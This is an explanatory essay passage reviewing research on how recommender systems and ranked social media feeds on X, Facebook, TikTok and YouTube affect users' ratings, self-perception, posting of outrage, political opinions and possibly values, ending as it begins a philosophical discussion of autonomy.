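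Psychologists call this anchoring. People making a judgement start from whatever number is available and don't move far enough away from it. In the best-known demonstration, spinning a wheel of fortune influenced people's guesses about how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Unlike those guesses, a film rating has no right answer. The MovieLens members were also rating films from memory, so the prediction may simply have filled a gap in what they remembered.

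In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues dealt with the memory problem by having people rate something new immediately after watching it in a laboratory. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers told most of them that a recommender system had predicted their rating, but the prediction was an invented number, either 1.5 or 4.5.

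| When and how viewers saw the prediction | Mean rating after a prediction of 1.5 | Mean rating after a prediction of 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. The gap of 0.70 is about 0.7 standard deviations, a medium to large effect.

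The prediction had much the same effect when people saw it after the episode, too late to change how funny the jokes seemed as they watched. It probably influenced them as they chose a rating. Someone unsure whether an episode deserves a 3 or a 3.5 can use the predicted rating to decide.

The researchers also concluded that people discount predictions from a system they don't trust, because the gap was smaller (0.25 rather than 0.70) among participants who were told the system was unfinished. The evidence for this is weaker, because each group had about 30 people and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

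In their second experiment, 197 people rated shows they knew, and a working recommender picked one they hadn't seen. The researchers showed some people the system's real prediction of their rating and others a prediction 1.5 points too high or too low. Those who saw the high one rated the show 0.40 above the real prediction, and those who saw the low one rated it 0.12 below. Showing the real prediction made no difference compared with showing none.

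In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes after seeing predictions that were wrong by 0.5 to 1.5 points. On average, their ratings moved 0.35 points for every point of error. The correlation between the error and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but varied widely, from −0.27 to 0.87, so at least one person's ratings tended to move away from the predictions. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, likewise describe the effect as continuous and linear.

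Anchoring can also make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose Ruth would give a joke 3 stars if she saw no prediction. The system predicts 4, so she gives it about 3.35. The prediction error appears to be 0.65 stars instead of 1, and the system trains on a rating that overstates how much she liked the joke.

These experiments measured ratings given within minutes of a prediction, so they can't show whether anyone's taste in comedy had changed a week later. The Minnesota group found that people were dissatisfied when predictions were inaccurate, and concluded that a system that deliberately gives false predictions gains influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term. Adomavicius and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that showing predictions as graphics biased people's ratings less than showing them as numbers, although no display removed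 the bias completely.

Social media feeds rarely show people a predicted rating. X estimates the chance that Ruth will reply to a post but doesn't show her the estimate. The nearest equivalent may be a survey like Meta's, which asks people whether a video matches their interests. They know the app chose the video for them, so they might take that as a hint that it does. But this hint is much vaguer than "4.5 out of 5", and these experiments didn't test hints like it.

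### Adverts as labels

People can also infer something about themselves from a recommendation that doesn't include a number. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) argue in *An Audience of One* that an advert can act as a social label if people believe an advertiser chose it for them because of what they did online. The idea comes from older research on labels. In a classic study described in The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, people who had given to charity were more likely to give again if someone had called them "charitable" after the first donation.

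In one of their four studies, 188 college students browsed the web for ten minutes and then saw an advert for an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some of them that the advert reflected their browsing, told others that it reflected details such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the browsing group were more likely to say that the advert implied they had sophisticated tastes in food, and more likely to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Students who were told that the advert reflected details such as their age and gender were no keener on the coupon than those who got no explanation.

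People may take an advert as evidence about themselves if they think the advertiser has observed their behaviour. An advertiser who knows only that Ruth is a 34-year-old woman can't tell her anything about her character, but one who has watched her browse might have noticed something she hasn't. Targeting by group can also annoy people. UCLA Anderson Review reports an experiment in which nearly 400 Black participants rated the fairness of adverts for sticking plasters on a scale from 1 to 9. They gave 6.24 to an advert aimed only at Black customers and 6.99 to one for a general audience.

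Another of the studies by Summers and colleagues came closer to changing a value. After people saw an advert for an environmentally friendly product that they thought matched their browsing, they felt more environmentally conscious and were more likely to donate to an environmental cause. Protecting nature is one of Schwartz's 19 values, and a donation costs money, unlike a discount coupon. But someone can feel more environmentally conscious for an afternoon without making nature a higher priority. A researcher would need to repeat Schwartz's questionnaire some weeks later to find out whether people's priorities had changed.

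The label also has to fit what people already know about their own behaviour. In one experiment, adverts for outdoor products had no effect on people who took no interest in outdoor activities. Rebecca Reczek says in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) that an advert must be "plausible to the consumer" to work. Someone who hikes occasionally might see an advert for boots and conclude that they are more outdoorsy than they had thought, but someone who never hikes will conclude that the advertiser has made a mistake. This evidence suggests that a label can strengthen a trait people already partly recognise in themselves but can't give them a new one.

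The researchers only pretended to target the adverts, and showed all 188 students the same one. A wrong guess can therefore change how people see themselves, as long as they can think of some behaviour that supports it.

If Ruth's feed filled up with motorcycle racing, she would assume the software had made a mistake. But if it filled up with quarrels, the idea that she enjoys fights would seem plausible, because she remembers replying to several. If she takes the feed as evidence about herself, she may begin to forget that she replied because the cruelty annoyed her.

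Ruth may also reject the label. The experiments used labels that most people would happily accept, such as "sophisticated" and "environmentally conscious", and few people want to think of themselves as quarrelsome. Targeting can provoke resistance as well. *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research in which personalised adverts nearly doubled people's sense of being under surveillance. On a seven-point scale, each extra point in their urge to resist lowered their willingness to buy by about half a point.

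The researchers, quoted in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?*, say that people who don't know an advert is targeted probably won't see it as a reflection of themselves. In 2016 few people recognised the small blue triangle that marks targeted adverts. But most TikTok users know that the app's main feed depends on what they have watched, so they may be more willing to treat it as a description of themselves.

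### TikTok as a mirror

Interviews with TikTok users suggest that many of them do think of the feed this way. In *Why's Everyone on TikTok Now?*, Bhandari and Bimo (2022) closely examined the app and interviewed users. They argue that people on older social networks worked out who they were largely by presenting themselves to friends, whereas people on TikTok repeatedly see a version of themselves in the videos the app selects. They call this version the "algorithmized self".

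Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 TikTok users for *The Algorithmic Crystal*, which compares the feed to a crystal instead of a flat mirror. The users thought the feed reflected several sides of them at once and changed as they did. It also gave them a brief sense of connection with strangers who seemed to resemble them.

Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, interviewed 15 American users about how they thought TikTok worked. Some had changed how they behaved in the app so that its picture of them would match how they saw themselves. Some also believed that TikTok suppressed posts connected with marginalised groups, which the researchers call the "identity strainer" theory. They resisted both on their own and with other users.

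To correct a feed, people need a sense of who they are that doesn't come from it. These users evidently had one, which suggests that people can keep a view of themselves that differs from the platform's. But they could express it only through actions that TikTok records. If Ruth tries to teach the system that she is kind by liking a dozen posts about volunteering, it learns only that she engages with such posts. People with less settled views of themselves, perhaps including many teenagers, might find it harder to notice when a feed misrepresents them.

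Interview studies with 15 or 24 participants can show how people think about their feeds, but not how common each way of thinking is. They also can't show whether the feed changed anyone. Suppose a man says TikTok realised that he loved pottery before he did. He may have discovered a taste he already had, acquired a new one or accepted a label that happened to fit, and he would probably describe all three in the same words.

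The mirror comparison also assumes that the software portrays users accurately. If TikTok users overestimate how well their feed suits them, as X's users did, some of them are learning about themselves from an inaccurate picture. An experiment could test this by showing people a random selection of videos, telling half of them that TikTok had chosen the videos for them, and then asking everyone to describe themselves.

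### What people learn from likes

Ruth also posts, and she can see from other users' likes and shares how well each post was received. Psychologists have long known that people tend to repeat actions that bring rewards. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether this is true of expressing moral outrage on Twitter.

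The researchers first needed a way to recognise outrage in millions of tweets. They counted a tweet as outraged if its author was reacting to something they saw as morally wrong, showed an emotion such as anger, disgust or contempt, and blamed someone or wanted them punished. Annotators labelled 26,000 tweets using this definition, and the researchers used the labels to train software that was about as reliable as expert human annotators.

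They then collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 people. Half of them had tweeted about the 2018 hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less political on the whole, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines removed from a plane by force. For each person, the researchers compared the number of outraged tweets the person posted on one day with the likes and shares their outraged tweets had received the day before. They adjusted for how much the person tweeted, their number of followers, their recent outrage and the response to their other tweets.

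When people got twice as many likes and shares for expressing outrage, they expressed 2 to 3 per cent more of it the next day they tweeted. The effect is small. Someone who normally posts two outraged tweets a day would post about one extra for every 20 days on which the response doubles. Brady and colleagues argue that such effects can add up over time, and that politicians and others with large followings may see much bigger jumps in response.

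In the same data, the longer people had been tweeting, the less the previous day's response affected them. They may have already learned what their followers liked. If so, the study may have missed a larger effect in their first months on Twitter.

Theories of learning also predict that people respond to surprises, so the researchers compared each day's response with the average for the previous week. A better response than usual led to more outrage in both groups, but a worse one led to less outrage only among the more political users. Brady and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to learn from a disappointing response because Twitter displays likes prominently but doesn't draw attention to their absence.

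This doesn't prove that likes cause outrage. A two-day scandal could bring Ruth extra likes on Monday and give her more to be angry about on Tuesday. The researchers got similar results when they controlled for events that affected everyone on a given day, but a dispute within Ruth's own circle could still have skewed the results. They therefore ran two experiments on a simulated version of Twitter, each with 120 people.

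Participants first read 12 tweets from their supposed new network. Half of the participants saw nine tweets expressing outrage, and the rest saw none. They then chose between posting an outraged and a neutral political tweet 30 times, with an incentive to collect as many likes as they could. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average for everyone.

People at first copied their network. On the first turn, before they had received any likes, those who had read mostly outraged tweets favoured the outraged option by about five to one, while those who had read neutral tweets favoured the neutral option by about 1.7 to one. Likes then raised the odds that someone would choose outrage by about 10 per cent per turn in the neutral group and 4 per cent in the outrage group, which had less to learn because it already favoured outrage.

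In the second experiment, people got more likes for posting like the rest of their network, which for the neutral group meant posting neutral tweets. That group learned to post neutral tweets at least as readily as the other group learned to post outraged ones.

### Expressing outrage and feeling it

Participants in those experiments chose between tweets that other people had written, and they had a reason to want likes regardless of what they believed. They may have learned what a crowd rewards without becoming angrier. Brady and colleagues say their conclusions concern the expression of outrage and not the emotion, which they couldn't measure. They suggest social media may separate the two, because feeling outraged is tiring but people can go on writing outraged posts after the feeling has faded.

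What people express can differ widely from what they value. Ceylan and Wood (2026) argue in *From likes to trusts* that people quickly learn to share attention-grabbing posts, even inaccurate ones, because those posts attract likes. Yet surveys indicate that users value accurate information. If so, likes have changed what people do without changing what they think is right. Ceylan and Wood propose also giving people credit for being trusted, which in their studies reduced misinformation without reducing engagement.

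A habit of posting might eventually change a person's values. People called "charitable" after one donation went on to make another, apparently because they wanted to act consistently with how they saw themselves. Ruth could similarly reread a year of her furious posts and decide that she must care a great deal about exposing hypocrites. She might also come to care about likes for their own sake, a form of what philosophers call "value capture". Both changes are plausible, but Brady and colleagues tracked people's tweets, not their values. To test for them, researchers would have to vary the likes people receive over several months and measure their values before and after.

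### How ranking affects what people post

The number of likes a post gets depends on how many people the platform shows it to, as well as on what share of them like it. Suppose Ruth writes a calm post about a new refugee centre and an angry one about its critics. X shows the calm post to 1,000 people, of whom 2 per cent like it, and the angry one to 4,000, of whom 1 per cent like it. Ruth sees 20 likes for the calm post and 40 for the angry one. She concludes that people prefer her when she is angry, although those who saw the calm post were twice as likely to like it.

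Brady and colleagues point out that ranking can shape people's moral behaviour in this way even if nobody at the company intends it to. Clementson (2026) extends this idea in a November commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. He argues that researchers have concentrated on whether a ranked feed changes its readers and have given too little attention to the people writing for it. Ranking spreads some messages more widely than others, posters learn which ones, and over time the supply of posts changes for everyone. He thinks this explains how ranking can do serious harm even when studies find mixed effects on readers' opinions.

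There is good evidence that posts with more moral and emotional words spread more widely. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) found this pattern, and *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and pooled the available studies. The 2025 paper estimated that sharing rose by about 13 per cent with each additional word of that kind (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 20 per cent). The Twitter study of outrage supports the next step in Clementson's argument, that posters learn from the response, though the effect it found was small.

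However, ranking may not be the main cause. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* compared seven platforms and found that when a user posted both better and worse news sources, the worse ones got more engagement on average, even where no algorithm ranked the posts. The paper suggests that readers' own preferences may be responsible. If so, people who post to a chronological feed would learn some of the same lessons, and ranking would at most reinforce them.

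Researchers have the least evidence for the last step, that ranking has changed what people post across a whole platform. They could test this when a platform changes its ranking formula. For example, the fall in ragebait that Nikita Bier reported on X could mean that X showed people fewer provocative posts, or that people wrote fewer of them. Researchers could find out by counting such posts among everything published on X, whether or not X promoted it.

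Clementson's argument also applies to experiments that randomly assign people to a ranked or a chronological feed on a live platform. Both groups see posts by people who have spent years learning which posts get ranked highly. If ranking has made everyone's posts angrier, both groups see those angrier posts, so comparing the groups won't reveal the effect.

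## Field experiments: do live feeds change what people think matters?

A live experiment can test whether people who read a ranked feed for some weeks end up with different views from similar people who use the same platform without one. It can't show how ranking has changed what everyone posts. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2020, and most found no change in political attitudes. The clearest exception was an experiment in which researchers gave a ranked feed to people on X who weren't using one.

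### Turning X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment with X users in the summer of 2023 without X's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The polling company YouGov surveyed Americans who used X at least several times a month, then randomly assigned each of them to the ranked feed (For You) or the chronological one (Following). Participants earned $2.50 if they kept to that feed and took a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 4,965 who took the second survey, about 85 per cent said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time.

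The researchers also asked which feed people had been using before the experiment. Most had used For You, X's default (3,759 people, or 76 per cent), and the rest had used Following (1,206 people, or 24 per cent). The experiment therefore switched the ranking on for about half of the Following users and off for about half of the For You users.

| Result after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
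|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The top row measures how far people favoured issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, when asked to rank policy areas by importance. Each person's score is 0, a third, two-thirds or 1. Switching the ranking on raised the average by 4.7 points, equivalent to about one person in seven moving up one step. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

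Gauthier and colleagues then combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), which is smaller than what researchers usually call a small difference. The experiment didn't change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that the feed had influenced specific positions without converting anyone to another party.

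Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on people who had been using the ranked feed. The index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.045 either way, judging by the published test result. That range rules out a change as large as the one in the other group.

The shift came mainly from Republicans and Independents. Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. The feed seems to have pushed people further in a direction they already leaned, much as the adverts in the labelling experiments strengthened traits people already saw in themselves.

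### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think that the ranked feed still affects what people see after they leave it. Suppose the ranked feed, For You, introduces Ruth to an activist who posts about crime, and she follows him. A month later she gets tired of For You and switches to Following. She still sees his posts, because Following shows posts from every account she follows, however she found it.

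The researchers have evidence for several steps of this explanation. Some participants ran a browser extension that collected the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Political activists wrote 21.5 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed and 27.3 per cent in the ranked one, while the share from news organisations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent, and that of liberal posts only from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent. People's views moved towards the conservative side, whose posts X promoted more, even though the ranked feed still contained nearly twice as many liberal posts.

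People also followed different accounts. Among the 2,387 participants who let the researchers see whom they followed, switching the ranking on raised the share who followed a conservative account from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent, and the extra activists they followed were all conservative. These people would also see more conservative posts if they went back to Following. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, so if a quarter of them began on the chronological feed, that estimate depends on about 150 people.

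If the explanation is right, the chronological feed is a less neutral baseline than it looks. In their audit of value misalignment on X, Epstein and colleagues treated the accounts people follow as their own choices, but X may have suggested some of those accounts. An audit that starts from followed accounts would then miss part of the ranking's influence.

The experiment doesn't show that people's opinions persist because of the accounts they follow. Ruth might read a few posts about Zelensky, change her mind and have no reason to change it back, whoever she follows. Following conservative accounts also seems to explain only part of the change in opinion. The share of people without a positive view of Zelensky rose by 7.4 points, twice the rise in the share who followed a conservative account. People who already followed one may have added more, but some must have changed their minds just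 by reading the ranked feed.

The table offers some further support for a lasting effect. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed held much the same views as those who had used it all along, as we would expect if the long-standing users had gone through the same change earlier. But the people who started on the chronological feed were slightly older than those already on the ranked feed, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for serious news.

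Those differences could mean that the ranking affects some people differently from others. Gauthier and colleagues checked this by reweighting each group to resemble the other in age, education and similar traits, and the asymmetry remained. But they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. Someone who chose to leave the default feed may react unusually strongly when a researcher pays them to go back to it. The experiment shows how the ranking affected people who had opted out of it, which most users never do.

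An experiment could separate these explanations by turning on participants' algorithmic feeds for seven weeks, turning them off again, and then removing newly followed accounts from the feeds of half the participants. If only that half drifted back towards their earlier views, the followed accounts would explain why the change had lasted. If neither half did, the new opinions would be persisting without those accounts.

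The results also come from a recommender that X has since replaced. Nobody has published a similar experiment on the new one, so the direction and size of its effect are unknown.

### What Meta's experiments took away

Before this, the best-known evidence on live feeds came from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party didn't change significantly.

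Many people took this to mean that feed algorithms have little political effect. In a Princeton SPIA news release (2023), Andrew Guess said that ranking substantially shapes what people see, but that the team found limited evidence of effects on their attitudes.

Everyone in that experiment started with a ranked feed, so it corresponds to the right-hand half of the table above, where Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when people left one. Neither study shows what happened when Facebook's users first got a ranked feed. That would be hard to find out now, because so few people have used Facebook without ranking. New users might be the only good candidates.

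Facebook's ranked feed was also unusual during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to it in that period to limit false claims about the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used other data from Meta to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of all news views fell by about 24 per cent around the time of the changes. Some of the apparent benefit of ranking may therefore have come from emergency measures that Meta later withdrew. This means that the experiment didn't test the ordinary feed, though it doesn't prove that the ordinary feed would have changed anyone's attitudes.

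The results of two other experiments from the same collaboration are harder to explain by the accounts people kept following, because these experiments directly reduced what people saw from certain sources. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from sources sharing people's politics by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 people. People saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed, including ideological extremity, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims.

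According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a team led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin removed posts by repeat spreaders of falsehoods from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 people for three months. None of the ten outcomes they measured on each platform changed, even among people who had seen the most such posts, though the estimates for that group are less precise.

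The small size of the change could explain the second of these results, since on Facebook the team removed only about three of the 250 posts that a person viewed each day. Size is a weaker explanation for the result of cutting like-minded sources, because that cut was large. But political information and news made up only a small fraction of what people saw from those sources, so most of the missing posts may have been about families, hobbies and sport, which are unlikely to change anyone's view of a candidate.

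Experiments that pay people to leave Facebook are another test of the persistence explanation because they also cut people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that one such experiment in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another, in 2020, lowered reported support for Trump, but the effect was too small to pass the test its researchers had set in advance. These results fit the idea that followed accounts matter, though leaving Facebook also removes arguments, advertisements and everything else on the site.

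### Twenty-three minutes of video

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether YouTube's recommendations radicalise people, as they are reputed to. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and used real videos and real recommendations, which they altered. Across four experiments with 8,883 people, they found almost no effect on political attitudes.

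In the first three experiments, each participant started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site recommended four videos. For some people, two agreed with the video they had just watched and two disagreed, while for others, three agreed and one disagreed. The three-to-one mix changed what people watched, but attitudes moved in only a few comparisons, all in one experiment, and by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

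But the difference between the two versions was small. The slanted recommendations raised the share of chosen videos that matched people's views by 6 percentage points for firm liberals and 12 for firm conservatives, or about a quarter to half of a video over four choices. The opening video had a larger effect. Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with different views from those who started with a liberal one, so the method could detect persuasion when the contrast was large enough.

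The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea, that watching increasingly extreme videos makes people more extreme. Liu and colleagues showed some people a series of videos about the minimum wage that grew steadily more extreme and showed others a series that stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme series also had little effect. The researchers had to construct it themselves because, in the real recommendations they had collected, extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

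Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, much longer than in most laboratory studies of persuasion, but they couldn't subscribe to a channel and return to it the next day. Liu and colleagues say that their results don't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, susceptible groups. The results are good evidence against the claim that one evening of slanted recommendations will radicalise an ordinary viewer, but we can learn little from them about the effects of seven weeks on X.

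### Moving the hostile posts

Switching a whole ranking system on or off changes many things at once, and the effects may partly cancel out. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed only one kind of post. A browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed on X and sent the political posts to a language model, which checked them for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

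The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published the results the following year. The 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who completed it saw their usual feeds for three days, and then the extension altered some people's feeds for a week. In one trial, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts so far down that the treated group saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

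The researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party's supporters, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both shifts are small on this scale, and both confidence intervals come close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to three years or more of change in American politics, which makes it sound large because feelings between the parties change slowly.

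Milli and colleagues found that people felt worse about their political opponents right after reading individual tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked, but said it was unclear whether ranking had lasting effects. Piccardi's results partly answer that question. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but in the final survey, the emotions they reported for the week were no different from other participants'. The change in their feelings about the other party was still there the day after the experiment ended, but nobody checked whether it lasted a month.

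The extension moved hostile posts whether or not the reader followed their authors. That may be why reducing exposure to those posts had an effect, while switching to a chronological feed on X or Facebook didn't.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but this doesn't show that hostile posts are worthless to a company. The repost rate fell from 0.74 to 0.46 per cent in the group that saw fewer hostile posts and rose from 0.52 to 1.07 per cent in the group that saw more. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if hostility drives engagement, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

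In a larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, with 9,386 people, from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three of the five through a competition among researchers. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity. A second did the same and demoted insults and moral outrage. A third added news from reliable outlets, a fourth showed political posts likely to appeal to both parties, and a fifth showed posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.

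| Outcome, averaged over the five rankings | Change |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap between warmth towards own party and the other | −1.5 degrees |
| Trust in people generally | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Quality of experiences on social media | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
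| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The effect on hostility is tiny and only just significant in a study with about ten main outcomes, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction, and the result resembles Piccardi's. The gap narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Their support for political violence, empathy with other groups, well-being and knowledge of the news didn't change.

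The experiment probably understates what a platform could do, because the extension worked only on computers and most people read their feeds on phones. But only 3,739 people answered the last survey, and although those who dropped out were similar across the groups, people who put up with an altered feed for months may not be typical.

People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 19 seconds more on X, which is the most useful result for judging whether a company could afford such a feed. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the one that keeps people on the platform longest. Adding news reduced hostility about as much as any of the five rankings, but it also made people's experiences on social media worse. They may have missed the posts that the news displaced.

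In both experiments, the researchers decided what the feed should promote, whereas Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ranked feeds by each user's own values. A ranking that makes people less hostile still influences them, even if most observers would approve of the result.

### Persistence, platform or choice of question?

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Views on issues | Hostility between parties |
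|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on | 7 weeks | Moved | No change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched off | 7 weeks | No change | No change |
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking switched off | 3 months | No change | No change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded sources | 2020 election | No change | No change |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted recommendations | 23 minutes | Almost none | Almost none |
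| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved | 1 week | – | Moved |
| Stray and colleagues | Constructive posts and news promoted | 6 months | – | Moved slightly |

The choice of question explains part of this pattern. Gauthier and colleagues asked about events in the news, on which people may have had few fixed opinions, and they say party loyalty and dislike of the other party are harder to change. Their experiment, which changed opinions but not loyalties, supports this. But Piccardi and colleagues shifted hostility between parties within a week. Such hostility may change only when hostile posts become much rarer or more common, and switching between X's two feeds is an imprecise way to bring that about.

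However, the choice of question can't explain why switching the ranking off had no effect. Gauthier and colleagues asked everyone the same questions on the same platform, and only the people who went from an unranked feed to a ranked one changed their answers.

Differences between platforms may also matter. X's ranking promoted conservative posts to Democrats, Republicans and Independents alike, so any influence pushed them all in the same direction and showed up in the average. If a ranking gave each side more of its own posts, people might move in opposite directions and the average could stay the same. Measures of polarisation should detect that kind of change, but they showed none on Facebook. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that X's ranking optimises for attention and that the political posts attracting the most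 attention happened to be conservative. If so, the same system might push people in a different direction in another country or year.

The simplest way to reconcile the X and Facebook results is that giving people a ranked feed and taking it away are different treatments. This fits all three experiments that switched a ranking on or off. But the evidence on switching it on comes from a single experiment on X, with 1,206 people who had chosen to avoid the ranking. Until someone repeats it, the Facebook results are weak evidence that ranking is harmless, and the X result is moderate evidence that it can shift opinions a little.

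### From policy priorities to values

No report of these experiments mentions measuring participants' basic values, with Schwartz's questionnaire or otherwise, before and after they used a feed. A limited search of PubMed and arXiv found no feed experiment that did, though one may exist elsewhere. Whether feeds change people's values is therefore untested.

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* reviews 25 experiments that tried to change how much importance people gave to Schwartz's values. They generally succeeded, with small to medium effects where the researchers reported a size. Most aimed to strengthen self-transcendence values, such as caring. But these experiments used tasks designed to change values, whereas a feed isn't designed for that and mixes posts expressing many different values. The review therefore shows only that values can change and that the questionnaire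 can detect a change.

The closest evidence from a live feed is the ranking of policy priorities on X. Like a value profile, the ranking measures relative importance. Saying that crime matters more than health care is a little like putting security above caring. The issues that gained priority also bring to mind the conservation values, such as societal security, that X was promoting a year later.

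But a person's priorities can change while the values behind them stay the same. Suppose Ruth cares equally about people's safety and their health. After seven weeks of posts about violent crime, she believes that crime in her town has doubled, and she moves it to the top of her list of priorities. She still cares equally about safety and health, but she now believes safety is under greater threat. If she read accurate crime figures and moved health care back to the top, the feed would have misinformed her without changing her values. If she accepted the figures but kept crime at the top, it would be more likely that her values had changed. Gauthier and colleagues didn't run a test like this, and their data can't distinguish the two cases.

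A direct test would need a large sample. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. If a feed moved values as much as X's feed moved political attitudes (0.12), about 1,100 people in each group would be enough. If the effect were closer to that in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge (about 0.03), they would need nearly 18,000. Researchers need fewer people if they measure everyone's values beforehand, because they can then subtract differences that existed from the start.

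Seven weeks may also be too short. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism at the University of Navarra, told Science Media Centre Spain that the X experiment can't show what years on a platform do. Values probably change more slowly than opinions about a president. Researchers would also have to say in advance which values they expected to change, because testing 19 values at the usual significance threshold would produce about one apparent change by chance alone.

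## Philosophical arguments: when does a feed undermine autonomy?

Even if researchers found that a feed had changed people's values, someone would still have to decide whether those people had lost anything. Philosophers usually answer this question by appealing to personal autonomy, but they disagree about what autonomy requires, so they can reach different conclusions about the same feed.

Suppose Ruth had never thought much about rivers until X showed her a video of sewage pouring into the one near her house. She watched it to the end, and more videos followed. Eight months later, she tests water samples at weekends and donates to a campaign for cleaner rivers. She knows the feed introduced her to the cause and is glad it did.

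### Does she approve of her own desire?

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish he didn't want one. If he lights it, he is moved by a desire he doesn't want to be moved by. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but many philosophers apply his idea to autonomy. In their view, people act autonomously when they are moved by desires they want to be moved by.

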